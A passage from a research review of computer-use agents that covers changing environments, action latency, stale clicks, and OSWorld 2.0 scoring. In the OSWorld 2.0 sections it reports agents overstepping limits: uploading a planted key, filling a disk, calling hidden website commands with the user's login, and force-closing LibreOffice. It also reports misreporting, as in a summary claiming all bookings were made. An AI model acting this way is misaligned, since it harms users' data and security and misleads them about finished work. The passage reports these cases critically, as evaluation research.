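| Qwen3.5-4B | 72.4% → 90.8% | 57.3% → 65.0% | 21.3% → 25.4% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.8% → 92.4% | 64.8% → 66.3% | 26.4% → 28.3% | 0% → 2.1% | 0% → 1.0% |

The jump from 3.00% to 70.34% on CostBench may have little to do with adapting to change. CostBench has a static mode and a dynamic mode, and Yang and colleagues don't state which one they used, but their GPT-4o figures are identical to those Qian and colleagues published for the static mode. The smallest model's share of invalid commands also fell from 19.8% to 0.2%, so it had clearly learned to use commands correctly, which helps in any environment. Completing a task doesn't require a good plan either. In the static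 mode, GPT-4o completed 90% of the tasks but found the cheapest sequence for only 14%.

ToolMaze allows a better test of whether training mainly taught the models to recover from faults, because it includes runs without faults. The 2B model gained about 11 points without faults and 10 points with them. The 4B model gained more without faults, and the 9B model gained slightly more with them. Most of the improvement looks like better use of commands in general, because models that had mainly learned to recover should have improved most in the runs with faults.

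Some results do suggest that the events mattered. Yang and colleagues trained the 4B model on half the data with all three sources of change, and then on equally large sets that each left one source out. When training left out changes to the environment, the model scored 19% instead of 24% on ToolMaze with faults, while its score without faults hardly changed. When training left out changes to the request, it scored 50% instead of 87% on CostBench, which is worse than before any training. The experiments lack a model trained on the same tasks with no events, which would show how much successful examples from the larger model help even when they contain no events.

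The training barely improved performance on Gaia2's adaptability and timed tasks. DynaWeave's clock doesn't advance while a model thinks, so its examples never show a model that it can fail a task by thinking too long. Yang and colleagues suggest that kinds of change missing from the examples may also explain why the trained models still struggle with wrong results that come without an error message.

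### Changes between versions

Software also changes between tasks. An update may move a file, rename a command or remove one, and an agent that remembers the old version can make mistakes even if nothing changes while it works.

*The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents ProEvolve, a system that generates successive versions of a simulated shop and an airline booking service. It keeps a map of the data, the commands and the connections between them, so removing a command also updates everything that depends on it. In each series of versions, ProEvolve starts with the original, adds a capability such as paying in instalments, then adds shortcuts that replace several commands with one, and finally removes some commands.

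GPT-5 completed 56% of its task stages in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% with shortcuts and 45% after the removal. Its commands per task rose from 8.1 in the original to 20.6 after the removal, which Li and colleagues attribute to retrying commands that no longer worked. Four of the five models did worse after the removal than in the original shop. ProEvolve generates new tasks for each version, so some of the difference may come from the tasks, as it does between Gaia2's groups. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in treating these comparisons as measurements of separate abilities, such as robustness.

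Li and colleagues also gave agents a record or a summary of their work on an earlier version of the shop. Most models then used fewer commands but did not complete more of their tasks, and some completed less. The memory saved them some searching, but it described the shop as it was before it changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception and did better with either kind of memory.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the goal the same and changes the conditions around it. One part of the benchmark turns 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench into chains of four or five versions, with the environment fixed during each attempt. In one chain, the agent always has to publish a web page on a server, but the publishing method, page location, permissions and code repository rules change from version to version.

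GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of the individual versions, but it solved every version in only 31.8% of the chains. Xu and colleagues take the lower figure as a sign that agents struggle with evolving environments. But completing a chain requires several successes, and five independent trials, each with a 62.8% chance of success, would all succeed only about 10% of the time. GPT-5.5 did much better than that, probably because some goals, like some of METR's tasks, are consistently easy and others consistently hard. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fewer versions, 53.8%, but completed more chains, 39.3%. To show that change itself is the problem, Xu and colleagues would have to compare later versions with equally difficult tasks that have no history.

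Their remedy for outdated memories, EvoMem, keeps a history of corrections. Whenever an agent overwrites a memory, EvoMem stores the old entry, the new one, the reason for the change and the evidence. For the shared folder, the history could record that sync.log was safe to archive until somebody installed the background program on a certain date. An agent that later works on a machine without that program would still have the older rule and a record of when it applied.

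EvoMem raised the average share of command-line chains completed across eight models from 21.5% to 27.6%, and GPT-5.5's share from 31.8% to 45.5%. The scaffold in this test normally has no long-term memory, so some of the gain may come from having any memory at all. Xu and colleagues also tested a scaffold that already had a memory, using questions about users whose preferences change over a long series of conversations, and EvoMem raised average accuracy from 47.3% to 49.0%. EvoMem seems to have been most useful for protecting earlier work. In a series of updates to real software projects, it reduced the share of attempts that broke something that had worked from 9.1% to 6.3% across three models.

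## Measurements of the delay between looking and acting

Many agents work from screenshots. The scaffold takes a screenshot, sends it to the model, waits several seconds for an answer and clicks at the coordinates the model has chosen. Suppose an agent is selecting old spreadsheets in a shared folder, with the oldest files listed first. While the model is reasoning, a background program writes to sync.log in the same folder. The log is now the newest file, so it moves to the bottom of the list, and every file that was below it moves up one row, including the spreadsheet the model has chosen. The agent clicks where that spreadsheet used to be and selects the next file instead.

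In Gaia2's timed tasks, slow agents missed deadlines. This click has no deadline to miss, but it still goes wrong because of the delay.

### How long the delay lasts

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured how long Claude Opus 4.6 took to go from screenshot to action on ten OSWorld tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. With ten tasks and so much variation, the true average for similar tasks could be from about 4 to 9 seconds. The delay also depends on the task and the model. It averaged 4.06 seconds when the same model had to press a button on a checkout page, and one attempt with Qwen3.6-plus took 35.2 seconds.

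*Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian et al., 2026) timed five agents on Android phones on three tasks, with ten trials of each. The average delay between looking and acting ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, and it depended more on the agent than on the task. AutoGLM averaged 4 to 5 seconds on all three tasks, while Mobile-Agent-v3 averaged 11 to 15. If a call comes in during the delay, the "answer" button can appear where the "send" button was, so that the agent answers the call instead of sending a message.

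A second delay comes after the action. A page needs time to load, so most scaffolds wait for a fixed period before taking the next screenshot. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, found that the official agent scripts for OSWorld wait between 0 and 10 seconds. In their runs, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle, but at least 15.8 seconds in the slowest 1% of steps, so no fixed wait suits both typical and slow steps.

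### Stale actions and badly timed observations

Su and colleagues define a stale action as one that was valid on the screen the agent observed but is invalid on the screen where it runs. They use a function v(a, s), which is 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it is not. If the agent chooses a after observing screen o, and the screen has become s by the time the action runs, the action is stale when v(a, o) = 1 and v(a, s) = 0. A click that was already wrong on the observed screen counts as an ordinary mistake.

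An observation is premature if the agent takes it before the screen has finished responding to the last action, and late if the screen was ready earlier but the agent waited. Movement on the screen is an unreliable sign of whether it is ready, since a clock can keep ticking on a finished page, and a page can pause halfway through loading.

The wasted time in one step is then:

W = max(0, t_next − t_ready) + c · (E + S)

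- t_next is when the agent takes its next observation, and t_ready is when the screen is ready for it.
- E is 1 if that observation is premature, and otherwise 0.
- S is 1 if the action was stale, and otherwise 0.
- c is the time lost on a wasted step.

Suppose a wasted step takes 8 seconds, no action is stale, and the screen takes 1, 2 and 9 seconds to settle after three actions.

| When the agent looks again | First step | Second step | Third step | Total wasted |
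|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 seconds | 1 s | 0 s | 8 s (premature) | 9 s |
| After 10 seconds | 9 s | 8 s | 1 s | 18 s |
| 0.65 seconds after the screen is ready | 0.65 s | 0.65 s | 0.65 s | 1.95 s |

Watching the screen helps because actions take different amounts of time to settle. If they all took the same time, a fixed wait of that length would waste no time. A stale action would add another 8 seconds to any row, and changing the wait after the action would not prevent it.

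*One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the effect of outdated information from that of slowness. An agent using Qwen3.8-27B had to click a balloon moving across the screen, with coordinates taken from either the first screenshot or the latest one before the click. The two conditions were otherwise the same, including how long the model took and when the click arrived. At 4, 8 and 16 pixels per second, the agent always missed with the old coordinates and always hit with the new ones, in 100 trials each.

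Newer coordinates do not help an agent that is too slow. In another of their tests, a notification disappeared after 4 seconds, but the same model needed 5.3 seconds to act. The model succeeded in every trial when the screen stayed unchanged until it acted, and in none when the notification disappeared after 4 seconds.

### An old problem for programmers

Programmers call this kind of error time-of-check to time-of-use. For example, a program might check that a user is allowed to change a file, then open the file by name. Between the two steps, another program can make the name point to a different file. The archive job has the same kind of gap between comparing the archive with the originals and deleting the originals.

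Operating systems offer several remedies for files. An atomic operation combines the check and the use so nothing can happen between them. A lock makes other programs wait. A program can also open the file first and do everything through that connection, which keeps pointing to the same file even if somebody changes the name.

Screens and web pages mostly lack such tools. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomicity for Agents* that browsers give an outside program no standard way to pause a page while the program decides what to do, so the page's scripts, timers and downloads keep running. Xu adds that pausing a whole desktop would mean freezing the operating system, which would break many applications. A click on coordinates also targets a position rather than a particular element, so it lands on whatever is there when it arrives.

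Jiang and colleagues propose two additions to browsers. The first would briefly freeze a small part of the page while the agent acts. The second would let the agent attach a condition to a click, such as "only if this is still the same button", and the browser would block the click if the condition no longer held. The second seems less disruptive because the page keeps running.

Agents that use commands instead of screenshots have the same problem between one command and the next. In *Mind the Gap*, a different paper with the same main title, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office software. In 56 of them, they judged that something the agent checked could change before a later command relied on it. This figure counts possible races, not failures. Fusing two commands into one cut the average gap between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds,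 because the model no longer had to read the first result before issuing the second command. Fusing therefore works only when the second command needs no new judgment from the model. In the archive job, a single command could compare each original with its archived copy and immediately delete the original if they match, which would shorten the gap but not eliminate it.

The delay is also a security problem, because someone who controls a web page or app can change the screen while an agent is reasoning, so that its next click does something harmful. Researchers who stage such changes choose the worst possible moment, so their results show that the weakness exists but not how often ordinary pages cause the same error by accident.

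### Checking just before acting

Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source agents on nine pages they built and on five real websites. Three agents, which identify a button by its place in the page's code instead of by coordinates, handled layout changes, but none of the ten handled content changes. In one case, the agent should buy a ticket only if it costs at most $600, but the price rises from $500 to $700 while the model is reasoning, so the agent should no longer press the button even though the button itself hasn't changed.

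Their remedy works in four steps.

1. When the agent observes the page, the scaffold attaches two monitors, which use functions already built into browsers.
2. While the model reasons, the monitors record new or missing elements, altered text, and changes in the size of elements.
3. Just before the action, the scaffold reads this record.
4. If the record is empty, the action runs. If not, the scaffold cancels the action and alerts the user.

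The researchers added this check to one of the vulnerable agents and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent acted wrongly at least once in every case without the check, and never with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step. Warning the agent in its instructions that pages may change made no difference, which makes sense because a warning gives the model no newer information.

An agent can score zero wrong actions without finishing its task, because a cancelled action counts as a success. The check also cancels actions in response to harmless changes, such as a new advertisement. On a page of share prices that updates every few seconds, it would probably stop almost every action an agent tried after ten seconds of reasoning.

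In this system, a gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between the check and the click. Jiang and colleagues ran two series of 1,000 trials in which they tried to time a page change to fall within that gap. They succeeded twice in one series and three times in the other. The risk per action should be even lower for accidental changes, though an agent that performs thousands of actions would eventually encounter one during the gap.

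Before each click, Xu's version takes a new screenshot and compares it with the earlier one, first around the target and then across the rest of the screen. Finally, it compares the list of open windows. The check takes less than 0.1 seconds. Unlike a monitor inside a web page, it detects when another application's window covers the browser. But it can't detect a change that leaves the picture the same, such as a button that looks identical but now submits the form somewhere else.

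Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attack, but with so few trials the true rate could still be close to 10%. Su and colleagues later ran the same check on web pages that change constantly, and success fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with one model and from 34.7% to 32.0% with another. Either drop could be due to chance. Su and colleagues attribute the drops to the check rejecting good actions, because comparing pixels can't distinguish a routine refresh from a change that matters to the click.

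### A small model that watches the screen

Su and colleagues built NightWatch to judge which changes matter. It runs a 0.8-billion-parameter model beside the main one and leaves the agent unchanged. When the screen changes, the small model examines it using a stream of ten frames per second and estimates probabilities for fixed questions such as "has a new dialog appeared?" Simple rules turn these probabilities into three interventions.

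- **Interrupt:** while the agent is reasoning, a probability of at least 0.5 that a dialog, an error or a different page has appeared cancels the reasoning. The agent starts the step again with a new screenshot.
- **Void:** just before an action, a probability of at least 0.8 that the target has gone, changed or disappeared behind something cancels the action.
- **Wake:** after an action, the agent gets its next screenshot once the screen has been still for 0.3 seconds and the small model is at least 99% sure that it has settled. The longest possible wait is 10 seconds.

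In a whack-a-mole game, the agent saw a mole in the centre hole and had a click ready 4.8 seconds later. The mole had moved by then, so NightWatch cancelled the click, and the agent hit the mole in its new hole. The agent won this game in all three runs with NightWatch and in none without it.

The wake rule is hard to get right because a page that stops moving may still be loading. Su and colleagues therefore trained the small model on recordings, labelling each moment by whether the screen changed in the following second. On held-out recordings, it correctly identified 183 of 196 finished screens and misclassified one of 201 unfinished ones.

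They then compared NightWatch with the usual fixed waits on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and on 49 tasks from DynaCU-Bench, which includes live dashboards, carousels and games. Each agent did every task three times. "Time outside reasoning" means all time except what the main model spends generating text.

| Measure | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, fixed waits | MiMo-V2.6-Flash, NightWatch | Qwen3.8-27B, fixed waits | Qwen3.8-27B, NightWatch |
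|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld success | 66.3% | 68.0% | 56.3% | 58.7% |
| OSWorld time outside reasoning | 197 s | 133 s | 190 s | 112 s |
| OSWorld total time | 666 s | 615 s | 702 s | 625 s |
| DynaCU-Bench success | 39.5% | 44.2% | 34.7% | 34.7% |

The time savings on OSWorld are the best-supported result. Time outside reasoning fell by 33% with one model and 41% with the other, and neither drop is likely to be due to chance. But reasoning takes up most of a run, so total time fell by only 8% and 11%. Almost all of the saving came from shorter waits, since NightWatch interrupted the agent about once every two tasks and cancelled an action about once every 33.

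OSWorld has few stale actions to cancel. Su and colleagues report that stale actions fell from 17.4% to 8.3% of steps with MiMo-V2.6-Flash, but this measure counts any sizeable change on the screen between the screenshot and the action. When they counted only changes at the spot where the agent was about to act, the rate fell from 1.2% to 0.8%. This narrower measure is closer to the formal definition, although it leaves out cases like the ticket price, where a change elsewhere on the page makes a click wrong.

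The improvement on DynaCU-Bench is much less certain. The rise from 39.5% to 44.2% is about seven more successes in 147 runs, and the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once stayed at 53.1%. When Su and colleagues reran the baseline, a fixed two-second wait, inside their own control program, it scored 33.3%, so two versions of the same baseline differ by more than the reported gain. Removing any one of the three interventions lowered the score to between 30.6% and 38.1%, which is some evidence that all three help on fast-changing pages. The interventions produced no gain with Qwen3.8-27B.

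On 21 of the 49 tasks, the agent failed every time, both with and without NightWatch. It needed about nine seconds of reasoning per step on these tasks, and the screen often changed faster than that. After an interruption, the agent has a newer screenshot but needs just as long to reason about it.

### Keeping the plan and changing the target

Chen and Wang compared three responses to a changing screen and found that restarting the model can even make things worse. The agent could keep its original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or keep the plan and replace only the outdated detail, such as the click coordinates. The results below are all for Qwen3.8-27B, with 100 trials each.

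| Change while the model reasons | Keep | Restart | Replace the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| Login code changes once | 0% | 98% | 100% |

Restarting works when the screen changes only once. If the screen keeps changing, the new answer is also out of date. At 2 pixels per second, the balloon was large enough for the original click to hit it, but it drifted out of reach during the restart. NightWatch limits this risk by ignoring changes it classifies as harmless and allowing at most two interruptions per step. The risk remains because its interruptions and cancellations both lead to a new round of reasoning.

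Replacing a detail takes about a thousandth of a second, while a restart added up to 6.1 seconds. However, Chen and Wang wrote a separate update method for each kind of task, and the tasks were small and artificial. A real application would first have to identify which detail is outdated. The method also fails when the plan itself is wrong. In a trading test, the signal switched during the delay and a different action was needed, so the model had to decide again.

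Once the agent has chosen a spreadsheet by name in the shared folder, the scaffold could just find the row where that name now appears in the file manager's list. But if a colleague has just opened the spreadsheet to work on it, the agent needs to reconsider.

### Information that appears between screenshots

An agent can miss information that appears and disappears between two screenshots, even when the screen looks the same before and after. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents DynamicGUIBench, a set of 149 tasks in which this can happen, drawn from ten desktop applications. In one, a login page briefly displays an instruction to click "Refresh" because of a cache error. An agent that takes its next screenshot after the message has gone sees an ordinary login page and keeps clicking "Login", and checking the screen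 again before the click would not reveal the problem.

The best ordinary agent, using Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 15.1% of the tasks, while the same model solved 25.8% of the standard OSWorld tasks. OpenAI's o3 solved 8.7%, down from 17.2% on OSWorld. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, so missing information may not explain the whole difference. Most of the models date from 2025 and many are small, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

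Liu and colleagues' agent, DynamicUI, records the screen continuously. It groups similar frames, describes one from each group and passes the most relevant to the model. With Qwen3-VL-8B, it solved 22.1% of the tasks, roughly ten more than the model did without it. Adding one or three evenly spaced frames instead raised the score to only 16.8% and 16.4%, respectively, so choosing the right frames seems to matter more than having more of them.

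Well-chosen frames alone raised the score to 17.4%. Most of the remaining gain came from a second model, GPT-5.4-mini, which reviewed the agent's progress and advised it on what to do next. When Qwen3-VL-8B also did the reviewing, the score fell to 11.3%, lower than with no recording.

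## Benchmark results on long desktop work

In 2024, when Xie and colleagues published OSWorld, people completed 72.36% of its 369 desktop tasks and the best model completed 12.24%. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, released a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. The lab fixed more than 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions, websites that had changed and unreliable checkers.

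In December 2025, Simular (2025), which makes computer-use agents, reported 72.6% for its Agent S, just above the human score. The margin is less than one task, and the human score dates from before the corrections, so the comparison is weak evidence that the agent had caught up with people. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% using only the screen, and the top agent at 90.2%.

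These tasks are short. The median task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and few involve more than two applications. Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld and concluded that a near-perfect score would mean a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on Linux.

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presented 108 much longer tasks in June. Two annotators estimated that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task. The desktop includes specialised programs, such as video editors and engineering software, and copies of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. In some tasks, the agent can question a simulated user, which is a second model given only a few relevant facts.

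The checker checks the final state against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. Ordinary programs score most of these, and a language model judges the rest, which make up 11.5% of the total score.

### An expense claim in 493 steps

One task is to claim back the costs of attending a conference and giving a talk at Stanford. The agent starts with the reimbursement rules open in a word processor, and with an email account, a bank account and the expense system open in a browser. In the published trajectory, it goes through these stages:

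1. It reads the rules, which give the account code for each type of expense and the documents to attach.
2. It searches the emails for receipts. One from Airbnb lists $1,846.00 for four nights, a $260.61 service fee, $247.38 in taxes and a total of $2,353.99. The agent has to pick out the total.
3. It opens an old expense report to find the employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
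4. It filters the bank transactions by travel and matches two flights and two Airbnb stays to their receipts.
5. It writes a short Python program that assembles screenshots of the evidence into three documents.
6. It fills in five expense lines, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits the claim.

The agent scored 0.76. It had entered the wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

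The task can also change midway, when a new email arrives that affects the claim. The agent then has to revise its plan and recheck what it has already entered. The published trajectory doesn't include this email, so readers can't tell from it how well the agent would have responded.

### Full and partial scores

Yuan and colleagues report a full score, which is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, and a partial score, which is the average share of the available points it earns. The expense claim therefore adds 0.76 to the partial total and nothing to the full total. The table gives the main launch results, with up to 500 steps allowed per task. With batching, an agent can send several actions before it looks at the screen again.

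| Agent | Batching | Full score | Partial score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 18.5% | 49.3% | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 13.9% | 49.1% | $36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | No | 2.8% | 21.5% | $4 |

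The two scores can differ widely even for a very good agent. Suppose a task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and an agent has an independent 95% chance of passing each one. Its expected partial score is 95%, but its chance of passing all 27 is only 25%. The 25% comes from the p^H formula, with checkpoints in place of steps.

Real checkpoints aren't independent. An agent with a separate 54.8% chance of passing each one would almost never pass all 27, yet Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of its tasks. Those tasks contribute 20.6 points to its partial score of 54.8%. The other 34.2 points come from the tasks it didn't finish, on which it averaged 43%. The same calculation gives 42% for GPT-5.5. The two agents got about equally far on the tasks they failed, and Opus 4.8 scored higher because it finished more tasks.

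The choice of score can also change the ranking. With batching, GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 on partial score but five points behind on full score. Developers can use partial scores to track progress long before an agent can finish any task. The full score is more useful to someone who wants to hand over a whole job without redoing it.

Agents completed a smaller share of tasks as the tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of those that take a person less than 45 minutes, 19% of those between 45 and 90 minutes, and none of the 17 that take 163 minutes or more. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M3 also completed none of those 17. The published breakdown doesn't include Opus 4.8, the best agent. Seventeen tasks are too few to show that the true completion rate is zero, because an agent with a 5% chance of completing each task would fail all of them 42% of the time.

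### Later scores and what they measure

Reports from August 2026 gave partial scores of 62.57% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 73% for Sai, a newer agent from Simular. These are comparable to the 54.8% partial score, not to the launch result of 20.6%, so they don't show a threefold improvement in two months.

Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) calls the 73% a "success rate". Steel.dev, a website that tracks agent scores, lists it as a partial score and gives Sai's full score as 28.25%. The method note in Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* says that OpenAI's result for GPT-5.6 Sol is also partial. The *Computer Use* leaderboard from Snorkel AI, which helped with the benchmark, lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.72% partial and 27.34% full. Sai therefore leads by ten points in partial score but by less than one point, or about one task, in full score.

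| Agent | Full score | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Sai, August | 28.3% | 73.0% | OSWorld 2.0, reported by Simular |
| Sai, October | 41.7% | 77.3% | OSWorld 2.1, reported by Simular |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, with modified tasks and grading |
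| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, on a subset that works offline |

The best full score has more than doubled since the launch. Some of the increase may come from changes to the benchmark, since Simular describes Opus 5's 77.7% as a result on OSWorld 2.1, a later release. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also has a second entry for Opus 5 at the same reasoning level, with a full score of 31.4% and a partial score of 68.3%. A different release or step limit might explain the gap. Yuan and colleagues recommend comparing scores only within one official release.

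Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* ranks Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second by partial score, although neither result comes from the standard test. Epoch AI charts the full score, so numbers taken from the two sites may be different measures.

### Messages that arrive during the work

Only 10 of the 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have the tag "dynamic environment", meaning that new information arrives during the work. Six have a tag for screens that keep changing between an agent's observation and its action. The benchmark therefore mainly tests long work in static environments.

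In one dynamic task, the agent fills in a purchase-order form according to rules a manager has posted in the team chat. While the agent is reading the purchase requests, the manager makes an exception for a camera. A later message raises the limit for hardware from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. The agent has to notice both messages and work out which of its earlier entries are now wrong. Opus 4.7 preserved the form's structure but missed an approval. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone.

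Yuan and colleagues count dynamic environments among the agents' main weaknesses. Their raw scores don't clearly support this, since GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each completed three of the ten dynamic tasks, a higher share than on the benchmark as a whole. But ten tasks is a very small sample, and an agent can complete a task without facing the intended difficulty. In a browser game that requires quick reactions, GPT-5.5 inserted a program into the page to read the picture and press the keys, so its own slowness no longer mattered. The researchers therefore also read the trajectories to check whether each agent had faced the intended difficulty.

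### Mistakes that agents leave in place

Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity. The agents made mistakes but often stopped without finding them, so the low figure doesn't reflect a low error rate. GPT-5.5 labelled the trajectories of four models, and people checked the labels. In 75% to 83% of the trajectories, depending on the model, the agent stopped with important work unfinished or without checking its result well enough. In the terms of the formal models, r was low because the agents didn't notice their errors.

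The labels also mark a possible mismatch between the visible result and the recorded one in 31% to 43% of trajectories, so some apparent failures may have been scored incorrectly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examines this problem.

Agents can check carefully when a document gives them a reason to. In a visa application, one agent found that the applicant's bank certificate showed $12,000 when the programme required $18,000. It stopped before the final signature and asked the user for a new certificate. The replacement was in a hidden folder under a random name, with the same account number and dates as the original, and the agent questioned it too. The agent had read a warning on the application website that insufficient funds would lead to rejection, whereas in the expense claim no warning appeared when the agent entered the wrong location.

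### Side effects behind a perfect score

For some of the tasks, Yuan and colleagues added eight kinds of checks for side effects that the main score ignores, such as leaked passwords, damaged documents, full disks and weakened security settings.

In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to complete a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab, a code-sharing site. The researchers had planted fake credentials in the project. The agent printed a file containing some of them and called them irrelevant. It then read a program that contained another key, but used it only to understand how the project ran. Finally, it uploaded that program with the key still in it and confirmed that all the files were there. It scored 1.0 on the task, but the separate check reported the leak.

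Another agent noticed that the disk had about 398 megabytes free but still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. These examples show that an agent can cause damage and still get a perfect score, but the paper gives no overall failure rate for the eight checks, so the examples don't show how common such damage is.

The researchers examined how agents responded to obstacles in 216 trajectories from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of them and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. In a hotel booking task, GPT-5.5 couldn't close a moving pop-up, so it searched the website's code and found commands that users never see. It called them with the user's login to open the checkout page, and it received a full score.

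Yuan and colleagues treat all these methods as unsafe, which seems too broad. Reading a setting from a file may be harmless and quicker than clicking through menus. Forcing an application to close is riskier because it can destroy unsaved work. The two models forced applications to close in 23 of the 216 trajectories. One agent repeatedly killed the office suite LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

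### Scoring the work along the way

When a benchmark checks only the final state, an agent that fails at once and one that nearly finishes may both score zero if neither has produced the final document. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides 305 tasks into 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, each of which depends on earlier ones. For each step in a set of trajectories, people labelled which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it.

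This labelling took more than 5,000 hours of human work, so a language model scores new agents. Its judgements of whether an agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels in 94.1% of cases, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals and steps that made progress, so the detailed counts of wasted effort are less reliable than the completion scores.

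The headline result is still the share of tasks in which the agent completes every subgoal that people judged possible.

| Agent | Tasks with every possible subgoal completed | Possible subgoals completed | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 60 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 58.0% | 42 |

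The GPT models completed more subgoals than the Claude models but no more whole tasks, so the Claude models must have missed more subgoals per failed task on average. This could happen if an agent gets stuck early and never reaches the later subgoals.

The step counts also show wasted actions, which the final score does not show. In one task, Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions. On impossible subgoals, it gave up after an average of about 10 steps, compared with 40 for Claude Sonnet 5.

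Subgoal scoring counts a subgoal as complete if any single step completes it, so an agent could save a file correctly, overwrite it ten steps later and still get credit. A final-state check would catch the overwritten file. With both, a developer would see what caused a failure and how it affected the user's files.

### Screen control and code tools

Clicking and typing are no longer the main problem for the best models. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (December 2026), a study by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, tested agents on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents saw the documents only as screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98%. They lost most of the remaining points on two tasks that involve following a drawn line, and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on the other 50.

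The 98% is a partial-credit score, since the checker gives credit for each correct item in the saved files. The tasks are also simpler than those in OSWorld 2.0 because the agent gets a short brief and the files it needs, whereas in the OSWorld 2.0 expense claim it has to find the evidence in several places and decide which figures belong in the form. The models are newer too, so the gap between 98% and the 78% on OSWorld 2.0 doesn't measure the effect of task length.

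Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same tasks and files, but replaced the browser with the ability to run code and view images. Scores rose by two to three points. The cost per attempt fell from $0.17 to $0.087 for GPT-6.1 Terra and from $2.90 to $0.94 for Opus 5.5. On 25 longer banking tasks, using code cut the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna. Because the same models did the same tasks both ways, this is good evidence that code is the better tool when an agent can access the files.

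Agents can't always use code instead of working through the screen. A bank's website may be usable only through the screen, and a task may depend on features that only the application provides. In an OSWorld 2.0 presentation task, GPT-5.5 watched a tutorial on animated 3D effects and produced a series of static images, although the task required objects that the user could edit.

Most of the remaining errors in the office study were values that agents misread on the screen. Misreading caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points for each of seven models that Artificial Analysis examined. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 ended with the agent reporting that the work was done and mentioning no limitations. Repeating the task often doesn't help, because 29% to 54% of the losses for four of the models were on items they got wrong every time.

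### Separating the work from the checking

An agent can catch some errors by rereading its results before it finishes. Simular reports that in an OSWorld 2.0 task requiring four vaccination appointments, its agent Sai opened all four saved bookings and compared their details with the request. Opus 4.7 had made only three bookings, but its summary stated that everything was booked. Simular chose this case to promote its product, so the example doesn't show how often rereading works.

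Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, built planning, memory and checking into a scaffold that uses one model in three roles.

- The manager keeps a list of requirements, finished files and established facts, and marks each as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It can't see or use the computer. It chooses the next piece of work and writes down what would count as success.
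- The executor does that piece of work, starting with an empty history. The scaffold deletes its history afterwards and keeps only a short report.
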